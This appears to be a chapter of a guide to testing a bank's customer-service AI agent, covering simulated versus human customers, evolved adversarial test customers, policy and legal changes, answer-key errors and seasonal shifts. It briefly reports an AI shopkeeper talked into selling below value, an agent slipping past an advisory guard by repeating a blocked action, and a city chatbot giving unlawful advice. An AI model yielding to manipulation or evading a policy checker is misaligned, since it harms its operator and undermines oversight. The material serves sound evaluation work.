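The reasons for testing with simulated users are largely practical. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 800 conversations on three sets of tasks in 2.4 hours, for about $37 in model charges, or less than five cents each. By comparison, Seshadri and colleagues expected each human participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A bank can also repeat the same simulated cases after each change to the agent, and test how the agent responds to abuse or attempted fraud without involving real accounts.

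Simulated customers are too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

This may be because people and simulated customers behaved differently in the conversations. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for a customer played by GPT-4o. They were polite in 15.3% of turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, whereas people gave less and left the agent to ask for the rest. People were also more likely to complain or demand that the agent waive a fee. A bank will learn little about whether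 its agent gives in to pressure if the simulated customer politely accepts the first refusal.

A more capable model does not reliably make a more realistic customer. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing. Telling a simulator how people behave may not fix the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, such instructions made some of the simulator's habits more human but moved the agent's success rates further from those with people. Seshadri and colleagues had somewhat more success telling a simulator to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the worst-matched groups.

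The evidence suggests that the bank can't correct its simulated results by subtracting ten or fifteen points from each, because the simulator's error differs between groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so average success with the simulator was 50% by construction. Speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6% on these tasks, almost exactly the simulated rate, while AAVE speakers averaged 39.4%, nearly 11 points below it.

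Even the accurate average was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain some of the first difference, since five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, but it is a less likely explanation for the second.

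The test result also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same agent, switching that model changed the success rate across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. In the medical study, Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, which did better than the people had and whose results were only weakly related to theirs. Using several simulators would show the bank how much its result depends on the simulator, but they could all be too cooperative in the same way.

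### Searching for customers the agent handles badly

A simulator that predicts success rates poorly can still be useful for finding faults. Xie and colleagues built a search for this purpose, which starts with the standard simulated customer. A language model reads that customer's conversations with the agent, looks for a behaviour that might expose a weakness, and rewrites the customer's instructions. The rewrite may change how the customer talks, but not what the customer wants or knows.

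If the agent does worse with the new customer on a small batch of tasks, the researchers run that customer on a separate set of tasks. They discard the customer if too many failures there come from the customer's own mistakes. After repeated rounds, they choose the remaining customer with the lowest success rate and test it on tasks not used in the search.

Checking the simulated customer for mistakes is essential because a low score means little if the customer gave the wrong order number. The researchers audited 872 conversations from an earlier test with difficult customers and found simulator errors serious enough to affect the task in 28.0% of them. By contrast, human reviewers examined 150 failures from the new search, judged 148 to be valid tests, and found an identifiable agent error in 143.

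The experiments used τ³-bench tasks, among others, and compared the evolved customers with several fixed types. These are the changes in GPT-5.4's success rate, in percentage points, compared with the standard simulated customer:

| Simulated customer | Telephone company | Airline | Shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional | −6.2 | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| Wanders off the subject | −14.2 | −2.0 | +6.2 |
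| Asks for unavailable services | +2.5 | −5.3 | +4.3 |
| Evolved by the search | −25.3 | −10.0 | −6.8 |

The damage a customer behaviour does depends on the business. Of the fixed behaviours, wandering off the subject did the most damage at the telephone company and none in the shop. The apparent gains probably don't need explaining, because each column covers only 50 to 54 tasks, with three attempts at each. Even for the evolved customers, the 95% intervals for the airline and shop include zero, as does the interval for a 5.8-point loss on banking tasks. The telephone-company loss is more certain, with an interval of 12.3 to 38.9 points. The search also lowered the success of six other agents at the telephone company, by between 13.0 and 39.5 points.

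However, the size of the effect depends heavily on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 points lower with the evolved telephone-company customer when GPT-5.4 also played that customer. With the same written instructions, the drop was 4.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash played the customer and 4.9 points when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Reporting 25 points as the effect of a personality would therefore be misleading.

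The search selects customers who cause failures, so an evolved customer's result should not be treated as a forecast either. Its practical value is in the transcripts. On the τ³-bench tasks, the customer behaviours that most often accompanied failures were giving little information, adding requests one at a time and asking for one step at a time. In some of these conversations GPT-5.4 stopped before dealing with everything the customer wanted, and in others it trusted the customer's report without checking it. The bank can write test cases for both faults, such as one in which an owner reports a second disputed charge only after the agent has dealt with the first.

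### Running the test at the bank

The bank defines its groups before it sees any results. "Small businesses" is probably too broad. An owner and a named employee may know different things about a charge, and an accountant may write on behalf of someone who knows more than either. First language, age and experience with disputes may matter too. The bank may not hold all these details, but it doesn't need to collect them from every customer because paid volunteers can describe themselves, as they did for Seshadri and colleagues.

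Next, the company draws cases for each group from disputes that small businesses have brought to its staff. It should choose them at random from a fixed period, because examples that staff pick as typical are likely to be tidier than the rest. The sample should include disputes that customers abandoned. The agent may ask questions that the old transcripts don't cover, so staff turn each file into a scenario that records what the customer wants, knows and can prove, and what the customer would mention only if asked. The scenario should keep the gaps and confusion of the original complaint.

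People from each group then play these scenarios in their own words, on test copies of the accounts. The bank needs two sets of cases for this:

- Cases common to all groups, such as a plain double charge, show whether the agent does worse with some people on the same problem.
- Cases drawn from each group's own files show what success rate to expect when that group arrives with its usual problems.

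If owners do as well as consumers on the cases both groups bring but worse on the cases only owners bring, the likely reason is that the owners' cases are harder, and the bank can send more of them to staff. If owners also do worse on the shared cases, the problem is more likely to be in the conversation. It might then help to have the agent read back the merchant, date and amount before it opens a dispute.

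The bank should use simulated customers before this stage, while it is still finding and fixing faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend broad comparisons with simulators, followed by a smaller human test that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The bank could run every scenario with two or three simulators and have people play the customer in a subset from each group. If staff read a simulated conversation and confirm that the agent made the error, the fault is real even though the customer was simulated. A simulated success is weaker evidence, because the agent might have failed with a less helpful customer. The bank should use the human results for the acceptance criteria.

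It should then report successes, serious errors and handovers for each group, with the number of cases beside every rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that owners bring three quarters of the disputes in the bank's pilot and named employees bring the rest. If the agent succeeds in 82% of owners' disputes and 58% of employees' disputes, its overall success rate is 76%. A bank that looked only at the total might spend months improving the agent for everyone when one group needed a different set of questions. Each group needs enough cases to detect such a gap.

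Participants can also say whether they think the agent solved their problem, but the bank should report those answers separately. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Errors in the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. But a customer can also be pleased with a credit that policy forbids, or unhappy with a correct refusal, so neither measure can replace the other.

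Tests with people are also limited, because the participants in all three human studies were acting. None of them stood to lose money over a disputed charge or had the illness in the scenario. Someone with a real problem may be more careful with the facts and much more persistent. The human test is better evidence than a simulation, but the bank still needs a pilot with real disputes.

### When the customers are not the only change

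Even real results can mislead if the company changes the agent while it adds customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the AI company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Customers who accepted the listed price would not have exposed that weakness.

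The shop did much better in the second phase, which added sites in New York and London. According to The Decoder, it became profitable and weeks of negative margins largely stopped. This is weak evidence that the agent can move successfully to new customers, because Anthropic had also switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, made the surrounding software more complex and given the agent a system for managing customer records. Anthropic notes that there was no completely clean break between the phases.

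The improvement is therefore little evidence of how the new customers affected the results. The newer models may have improved the results more than the new customers worsened them, or customers in New York and London may have haggled less. To find out which, Anthropic would need to test both the old and new versions with both groups of customers, the same four-way comparison a bank needs when its supplier replaces the model.

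Profit is also too broad a measure, because a shop can earn more overall while granting discounts it should refuse. In its own pilot, the bank should count how many customers in each group asked for an exception and how many got one that the policy forbids.

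## Testing the agent under new company policies and legal rules

The agent reads its policy from a document, and a new policy can change the right answer to a case (concept shift). The company can replace the document and keep the old validation only if the agent takes its rules from the document alone and the new text gives one right answer to every case. Either condition can fail, although a clear new sentence in the policy can help a great deal.

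### Changing only the written rule

In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the claim directly. They looked for τ-bench airline and shop tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and found ten in which the written policy conflicted with the result in the answer key. They treated the answer key as what the company wanted and the policy as a faulty description of it. They wrote a clarification for each of the four faulty rules.

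| Written rule | Clarification | Tasks affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensate for a delay if the customer wants to change or cancel | Compensate eligible customers whether or not they want to change or cancel | 3 |
| Do not change the destination | Allow another airport that serves the same city | 1 |
| Travel insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons | Accept other personal reasons too | 3 |
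| Exchange an item only for a different version of the product | Allow an identical replacement if the item is defective | 3 |

They then wrote three "sister tasks" for each affected task. In one original task, a customer complains about a delayed flight halfway through booking another and gives the wrong number of passengers. In the first, simplified sister task, the customer only complains and declines any change. The second uses a different customer with a different booking. In the third and hardest, the customer doesn't know the reservation number and again miscounts the passengers. This produced 21 airline tasks and nine shop tasks.

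The researchers also built PolicyBank, a memory that tries to work out the clarifications automatically. After each task, a second language model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback. It then adds or revises an entry that states when a tool applies, what to check first and who qualifies. These are the airline results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the agent had besides the policy | Sister tasks, average success | Sister tasks, success in all four attempts | Original tasks, average success | Original tasks, success in all four attempts |
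| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1% | 0% | 66% | 58% |
| Hand-written clarifications | 90% | 87% | 68% | 68% |
| PolicyBank, with pass or fail and an explanation | 74% | 48% | 70% | 59% |
| PolicyBank, with pass or fail only | 31% | 0% | 65% | 52% |

The second row is good evidence for the company that wants to swap documents. The customers and the model stayed the same, and adding a few sentences raised success from almost zero to 90% without lowering average performance on the original tasks. But all 21 tasks come from three rules, and each clarification made the rule more generous. An agent that tends to grant requests may handle such changes easily. A stricter rule that requires the agent to refuse what it used to allow needs its own test. Success was also lower on the hardest sister tasks, even with the clarifications.

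Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 30% of the airline sister tasks with no clarification, compared with 1% for Gemini. These count as successes because the answer key required more than the written policy allowed. If a bank means its policy literally, going beyond it is an error. A bank that replaces the model and the policy together therefore needs to check how strictly the new model follows the text.

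The automatic version shows that a correction can affect cases it wasn't meant to change. After one failed task, PolicyBank learned to accept more reasons for cancelling an insured flight. The agent then solved the sister tasks but also allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. Further feedback narrowed the rule again. A bank that tested only the cases it meant to change would have missed the new error.

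### Where an old rule can survive

Replacing the policy document doesn't remove copies of the old rule from the agent's examples, memory and tools. The agent may also fail to read the right part of the new document. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an agent that chooses which policy sections to load. When a customer wanted to add bags to a booking, the agent loaded the section on changing bookings. The free baggage allowances were in the section on making bookings, so the agent charged the customer $100 for two bags that should have been free. It failed all six attempts at the task. The fix was an instruction to load both sections.

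The paper attributes 43.8% of such problems to missing rules, 43.6% to rules the agent did not follow, 8.7% to unclear or wrong rules, and 3.9% to rules the agent did not load. These proportions come from one system, but they suggest that a clearer document would fix only some of a bank's failures.

Leftover figures can also mislead an agent that has been given the full rules. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, tested this with 69 bankruptcy cases adapted from OpenExempt, a legal benchmark. They asked three models how much of a couple's property would remain unprotected from creditors. One version of the prompt included the benchmark's partial results, some of which understated the protection available. A second version had corrected partial results, and a third had none.

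| Model | Correct with the original partial results | Correct with corrected ones | Correct with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

All three models did best with no partial results. This gives a bank reason to delete old worked examples when it changes a rule, rather than rely on the new document to override them. The evidence is limited, because the faulty figures did not come from an outdated policy and each model answered each version only once.

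Memories of earlier cases need the same attention. An agent may have stored a note that a customer's late dispute was refused, although the current policy would accept it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies conflicts between stored memories and written procedures when neither has been given priority, so it can measure only which source the agent favours, not whether the agent chose correctly. The bank can make correctness testable by deciding, before testing starts, that the current policy overrides every memory.

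Finally, software can enforce the old rule even when the agent understands the new one. If the function that opens a dispute still rejects anything older than 60 days, the agent may read the new policy correctly, receive an error and tell the customer that the dispute is too late. Letter templates can also repeat the old deadline.

### Guarding single actions and guiding the workflow

Companies often add a guard that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A guard on the dispute function can block a credit that the policy forbids, but it does nothing about steps the agent skipped earlier. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared this kind of guard with one that follows the whole procedure. The difference matters most for τ²-bench's telephone company, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone and check the result. The customer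 makes the change, so a guard on the agent's changes to the account may have nothing to check.

PolicyGuide first turns the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. After each message from the customer, a second language model tracks the progress of each request and gives the agent the next requirement to meet. If the agent tries to change data too early, the software blocks the first attempt and sends a correction. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts.

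| Business | Tasks | No guard | Guard on single actions | PolicyGuide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telephone company | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences in the shop are small and not statistically significant. At the airline, the best choice depends on whether the company worries more about mishandling requests it should refuse or failing to complete changes it permits. The single-action guard correctly handled every task that called for a refusal in all four attempts, while PolicyGuide did so for 91.7% of those tasks. PolicyGuide completed 34.6% of permitted changes, compared with 19.2% for the single-action guard.

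On a smaller set of shop tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0% when it had the graph in its instructions but no outside checker. The agent therefore needs testing after a policy is rewritten as a flowchart, even if the rules stay the same.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the telephone company's procedure, using 160 runs. Without a guard, 17.5% of the runs reached the right result with all the required steps in order. PolicyGuide raised this to 56.2%, but more than a third of its successful runs still failed at least one procedural check. A bank that must identify a customer before discussing an account should test that step separately from the final decision.

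The size of PolicyGuide's gain on the telephone-company tasks is hard to generalise. Without a guard, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.4% on these tasks, but LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists the same model at 98.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Differences in the agent's settings, the simulated customer or the version of the tasks could explain the gap. If an agent really succeeded 99% of the time, PolicyGuide could add almost nothing. There is more room for improvement on τ³-bench's banking tasks, where the top three models listed by Artificial Analysis all score near 50%.

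The experiments also used one fixed graph for each business, so they don't show what happens after a policy change. Because the graph is a separate copy of the policy, if the bank updates the document but not the graph, the checker will keep steering the agent towards the old deadline. Kang and colleagues warn that a generated graph can reproduce the policy's errors or add restrictions of its own, and they call for policy owners to review it. Their version of the checker is also advisory, because an agent can get a blocked action through by immediately repeating it.

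### Checking the answer key first

The bank has to update the expected answers before it retests the agent. Otherwise, the test would count decisions that are correct under the new deadline as failures.

Even in public benchmarks, people disagree about whether the policy or the answer key is wrong when the two conflict. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from Princeton University's agent rankings, describes a shortened set of τ-bench airline tasks that leaves out those with known faults. In some of the faulty tasks, the answer key includes cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling, or compensating customers who don't meet the written conditions. These look like the same kinds of mismatch that Choi and colleagues treated as gaps in the policy. Princeton removed such tasks, others changed the answer key to match the policy, and Choi and colleagues changed the policy to match the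 answer key. A bank that finds such a mismatch can't tell from the mismatch alone which correction is right.

Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks that test how well models apply written rules. In one set of tax problems, the instructions required any negative subtotal on one line to be changed to zero, but the program that produced the answer key left out this step. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 answers. When the researchers rescored the models' existing responses, the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 correct answers to four.

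An answer key can also accept work that violates the instructions. In a scheduling task, the instructions allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the checker allowed 24 hours. A budgeting task required the agent to tell three managers their total costs and whether their budgets were sufficient. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but all three judgements reversed, and the checker gave them full marks. A bank could make the same mistake by checking that a refusal letter contains the right date without checking that the refusal was correct.

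Benchmark maintainers sometimes change a rule to match the stored answers. SOP-Bench, a benchmark of company procedures, includes an account with four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising. The original rule chose the category with the highest score, so the right outcome was no action. The maintainers then gave priority to categories that require closing an account, which made closure the right outcome on the same facts. Xiao and Cai used a program to apply the amended rule to all 200 cases, and every result matched the stored answer. The program did not use a language model, so this result does not show that agents can follow a changed rule. In a real company, changing the rule to repair a test would also change how the company treats customers.

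With little effort, the bank can search for identical cases with different expected answers. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of such cases in a benchmark of policy violations, and no consistent agent could match every label in them. The bank can also have a language model compare each expected action with the policy. The auditing instructions in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) accept an action only if the policy states it explicitly or a required procedure necessarily implies it. This would catch an expected credit with no basis in the policy, but it would not show whether the bank had forgotten to put the credit into the policy, so the policy's owner still has to review the mismatches.

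### Testing a rule change with pairs

The main test runs the same case under the old and new policies, keeping the customer's words, the account, the current date, the model and all other rules the same. Suppose the hypothetical bank lets customers dispute a charge up to 60 days after the statement that shows it, and plans to extend the deadline to 90 days. A shop owner reports a double charge 75 days after the statement. The agent should refuse the dispute under the old policy and open it under the new one.

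The bank also needs cases on each side of both deadlines, as well as cases whose outcome should stay the same.

| Days after the statement | Right answer under the 60-day policy | Right answer under the 90-day policy | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Open | Open | Nothing should change |
| 60 | Open | Open | Last day of the old period |
| 61 | Refuse | Open | First day that the change affects |
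| 75 | Refuse | Open | Middle of the changed range |
| 90 | Refuse | Open | Last day of the new period |
| 91 | Refuse | Refuse | First day outside the new period |
| 120 | Refuse | Refuse | Nothing should change |

To write the table, the bank has to decide whether day 90 counts, which time zone sets the date, and whether the longer deadline covers statements sent before the change. It also needs a rule for customers it refused last month whose disputes would now meet the deadline.

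A general retest could miss a complete failure to adopt the new deadline. Suppose 2% of disputes arrive between day 61 and day 90, the period the change was meant to cover, and the agent refuses them all. If it still succeeds on 93.4% of the rest, its overall success rate falls by 1.9 points to 91.5%, and the bank might dismiss that fall as chance.

The bank therefore collects 50 otherwise valid disputes from the changed range and runs each under both policies. These invented results show what the pairs add:

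| Decision under the 60-day policy | Decision under the 90-day policy | Pairs | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Open | 38 | The agent applied the deadline it was given |
| Refuse | Refuse | 8 | An old rule survived, or the agent found another reason to refuse |
| Open | Open | 3 | The agent ignored the deadline |
| Open | Refuse | 1 | The agent mixed up the versions, or its results vary by chance |

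If the bank looked only at the new policy, it would count 41 successes out of 50, or 82%. In three of those, the agent would have opened the dispute under either policy, so only 38 pairs show it responding correctly to the change. The bank should check the logs for the eight pairs in which the agent refused under both policies. If the agent never opened the new document, the bank should fix the search. If it tried to open the dispute and got an error, the bank should fix the function. If neither happened, the bank should remove old examples and memories and run the pairs again.

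Two mistakes can also produce a correct result. In another case from Xiao and Cai, a tax program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but still reached the correct total of $4,000 in exemptions. An agent that kept the 60-day rule but counted from the day the customer noticed the charge could likewise open a 75-day dispute correctly. Varying the statement date, the purchase date and the date the customer noticed the charge would expose the error.

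The bank should then test whether the change affects related rules. For example, the longer deadline should not make the agent more lenient about missing proof of a cancelled subscription. The bank should also repeat each run, because a rule that the agent applies only some of the time is not much use to customers.

A further pair of tests can show whether the agent fails to apply a rule it can state correctly. The bank asks the agent directly whether a dispute filed after 75 days is in time, then tests it in a full conversation with a customer who has the same dispute. *R2A-Sales* (2026), a test for sales agents, uses such pairs, with the same policy, facts and evidence in both forms. It also fixes the wordings in advance, so nobody can add easier ones after seeing the results. If the agent answers the question correctly but refuses the customer, the fault is more likely to lie in the procedure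 or the conversation than in the rule, so rewriting the rule may not help.

### Rules that come from law

The bank can extend its own deadline, but its policy can't shorten the time that the law gives customers. In the United States, Regulation Z gives consumers 60 days from the first statement showing a credit-card billing error to notify the card issuer in writing. These dispute rules generally exclude business credit. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive sets an outer limit of 13 months from the debit date for reporting an unauthorised payment, and lets a bank agree a different limit with a business customer. A 90-day deadline would therefore give American consumers more time than Regulation Z requires for billing errors, but it would be far too short for European consumers reporting unauthorised payments.

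Pairs work here too. The bank can keep the charge and the customer's words the same and change only the country, or only whether the account belongs to a consumer or a business. Each case needs a date as well, because a correct answer from last year may now be wrong. The bank's lawyers should supply the expected answers, with the legal text and the date from which it applies. (Laws on whether the bank may use the agent at all are a separate matter.)

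The law can change in practice while its text stays the same. In May 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an interpretation that treated certain "buy now, pay later" lenders as card issuers under Regulation Z, including duties to investigate disputes. It withdrew the interpretation in May 2025. An agent given only the regulation's text could not have detected either change. A bank that watches only for new statutes would also miss such changes, so it should keep a dated record of the official guidance it relies on.

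Tests provide some evidence that access to legal documents doesn't prevent outdated answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that search legal databases before answering, and found false or wrongly supported answers in 17% to 33% of responses, depending on the tool. In one response, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The overall rates include many kinds of error, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often an agent will apply old law. The tools date from 2024 and may have improved, but the example still shows that a search can fail because an overruled case can match the question perfectly.

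Leaving legal text out of a test creates a different risk. Xiao and Cai found a legal test question whose answer depended on a tax-rate schedule that the benchmark had cut from the supplied statute. A model could answer correctly only if it already knew the rates or guessed them. A model that relied on remembered rates would answer incorrectly after the rates changed. If a bank tests an agent without supplying the necessary provision, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent read the current law.

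New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot had wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, shops that they could refuse cash, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. Refusing vouchers or cash is legal in many other parts of the United States, so the chatbot may have been giving the usual rule instead of the city's. That can't explain the answer on tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them.

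The city kept the chatbot online and relied on warnings that its answers could be wrong. In early 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. The chatbot only gave information, but a business owner who followed its answers could have broken the law. A short test on rules that differ between New York and other places would probably have found at least two of the errors before launch.

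### Settling an unclear rule

The person who owns the policy should settle an unclear rule before anyone scores the agent on it. For the bank's deadline, that is the manager responsible for disputes, with the legal department deciding any point of law. The testers can report the problem and propose wordings, but they shouldn't settle the rule themselves, because their choice could become the bank's policy without anyone approving it.

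PolicyBank carries this risk. It turns feedback from a developer or test engineer into a rule for later customers. The difference between 31% and 74% success shows how much that person's explanation matters, but Choi and colleagues assume the explanation is right. Even the hand-written rule on travel insurance is described in one place as covering legitimate unforeseen circumstances and in another as covering any reason the customer states. A customer who simply changed plans could get a different answer under each version. The policy owner should settle such a case with a dated ruling that includes one example that is covered and one that isn't.

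Some rules leave room for judgement. In SOP-Bench's traffic-fraud cases, suspension is the default for a medium-risk account, but the investigator may give a warning instead. The answer key contains 50 suspensions and 39 warnings for these accounts. Scoring the agent against one stored answer could penalise a decision the policy permits. The bank should instead list all the acceptable outcomes and the reasons each one requires, or tell the agent to leave the decision to a person.

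While a rule is unsettled, the agent should avoid any step that decides the matter. Suppose the bank has not decided whether the 90-day deadline covers older statements, and the shop owner's statement was issued before the change. The agent can record the complaint and the time it arrived, collect the evidence and pass the case to staff. It should tell the owner that a person will decide, without promising a credit or calling the dispute late. Even a refusal that seems cautious could cause the owner to lose a valid claim.

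Until the policy owner has ruled, the test should check only that the agent recorded the complaint and handed it over properly. After the ruling, the bank adds the right answer to the key and runs the cases again. It can rescore the old transcripts instead only if the rule given to the agent has not changed. If the ruling added text to the policy, the old transcripts show how the agent behaved without that text.

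## Testing for other times and operating conditions

An agent's results can change even if its customers and policy stay the same, because its cases and working conditions vary over the day and the year. Suppose the bank drew its 1,000 consumer disputes from March to May. It then has no evidence of how the agent performs in January, when customers dispute gifts that never arrived, or on the Monday after a public holiday, when the account system slows down and staff fall behind on handovers.

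Some of these changes recur. The bank has files from last January and from its busiest Mondays, so it can test the agent on them and estimate its success rate under those conditions. Other changes have no precedent in its records, such as a pandemic or a supplier's update that lets the agent read far more text at once. For those, the bank can only run stress tests, in which it makes conditions worse and watches how the agent fails. These tests can't give an expected success rate, because nobody knows how often the new condition will occur or exactly what form it will take.

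### Holding out whole periods

Testers often choose test cases at random, which gives too favourable a result if conditions change over time. Suppose a merchant charges hundreds of customers twice one weekend in April, and 40 of them complain to the bank. A random split might put 30 of these disputes among the cases that developers use to write the agent's instructions and the other ten in the test. The agent will probably do well on those ten, but that is little evidence of how well it will handle the next merchant's mistake.

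The bank can avoid this by holding out whole periods. It keeps all disputes from last November, December and January away from the developers, and makes sure that none reach the agent through worked examples or memories. It then scores the agent on each month separately, using the current policy for the expected answers so that a change in the rules doesn't look like a change of season. These results are invented:

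| Period | Simple, moderate and complex disputes | Success predicted from the case mix | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March to May | 70%, 25%, 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| November | 65%, 27%, 8% | 92.2% | 92% |
| December | 60%, 30%, 10% | 91.2% | 91% |
| January | 50%, 30%, 20% | 87.5% | 81% |

The agent does about as well in November and December as the case mix predicts. In January it does 6.5 points worse than predicted, so the bank should read the failed cases. It might find many disputes over gifts that the shop had already promised to refund, a type of dispute that was rare in spring.

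The disputes in this test all come from the same January, a problem that adding more disputes from that month would not solve. If the agent's true success rate varies from one January to the next with a standard deviation of σ, an average over m Januaries still has an uncertainty of about σ/√m, however many disputes each contains. If σ is four percentage points, the uncertainty is four points with one January and two points with four. But the oldest disputes may involve products the bank no longer sells, which would make them a poorer guide to the agent's current performance.

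The held-out period must also be old enough for the bank to know how the cases in it ended. If merchants have several weeks to contest a decision, last month's results will look better than they are.

### Zillow and the turn of a market

Delayed results were a bigger problem for Zillow, an American property company that bought homes to resell and used an algorithm to forecast prices. In the third quarter of 2021, its Zillow Offers programme bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Announcing the quarter's results, chief executive Rich Barton said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected, and that it would close the programme (Zillow Group, 2021).

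ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found it too hard to forecast home prices more than six months ahead. A six-month forecast made in January can't be checked until July. The home-buying programme began in 2018, so its own purchases could have provided only about six non-overlapping test periods.

The housing market also changed quickly. According to Bank of America figures cited in Fortune (2021), the number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000 was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3%. Part of the 48% increase probably reflects weak sales early in the pandemic. Still, a test that ended in spring would have missed the slowdown. House prices have turned sharply before, so a company can test the agent on data from those periods, although the next turn may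 have different causes.

It is less clear how much the forecasts were to blame, and the $304 million loss shouldn't be attributed to them alone. *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* (Daily Herald, 2021) reports that Zillow had paused buying two weeks before the closure, citing a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies. ZDNet also lists the amount of capital the business needed as a factor. The backlog and forecast error are compatible explanations, because a house that waits months for a builder sells later, and its price forecast has to hold for longer. The loss also grew with the number of homes Zillow chose to buy.

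The same thing could happen at the bank. If staff normally settle a handed-over dispute in two days but take three weeks in January, a validation done at the normal pace doesn't cover what the agent promises customers about timing in January.

### A surge with no precedent

The credit-scoring company FICO makes software that scores card purchases from 1 to 999 for likely fraud, and about 9,000 financial institutions rely on it. Prothom Alo's *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, a Reuters report, describes how the software made errors in early 2020, when the pandemic moved shoppers online. Data from earlier years could not have shown this change. Online purchases had historically been fraudulent more often than purchases in shops, so the software treated the surge as fraud and flagged millions of legitimate purchases for banks to deny.

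FICO says customers ultimately faced few denials because automatic alerts went to 20 analysts who monitor the system. Shopping habits were changing too fast for the analysts to rebuild the software, so FICO advised American clients to review and reject only purchases scoring above 900, instead of 850. FICO says clients avoided reviewing 67% of the legitimate purchases above the old threshold as a result. It also says they detected 25% more of total US fraud in the first six months than expected, though that figure depends on the company's estimate of what to expect in a very unusual period.

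A case-mix calculation would have made the same mistake as the software. It would have raised the share of online purchases but kept their old assumed fraud rate. Honest customers had moved online, so an online purchase was weaker evidence of fraud than before.

A stress test might have exposed the weakness even if nobody foresaw a pandemic. The tester takes last year's legitimate purchases, relabels a growing share of the in-person ones as online, and counts how many the software rejects. If the count passes the acceptable limit once 40% of purchases are online, the company knows its evidence supports relying on the software only below that share. The bank can test its agent similarly by multiplying the number of disputes about undelivered goods by two, five and ten.

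### Old instructions with a larger context limit

A change in conditions can also look like an improvement. For example, raising a model's context limit, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once, allows longer sessions and more documents. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether instructions derived under one limit still work under another.

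They had a stronger model read an agent's earlier runs and condense the lessons into a playbook, a few hundred words of instructions. They then froze each playbook and used it with other tasks, models and settings. One playbook came from a search agent with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The researchers gave it to another model, Qwen3-32B, with a limit of about 128,000:

| Qwen3-32B with the 128,000-token limit | Without the playbook | With the playbook |
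| --- | --- | --- |
| Search calls per run | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| All tool calls per run | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Runs longer than 30 turns | 8% | 25% |
| Runs that repeat an identical search | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| Runs that submit an answer within ten tool calls | 78% | 30% |

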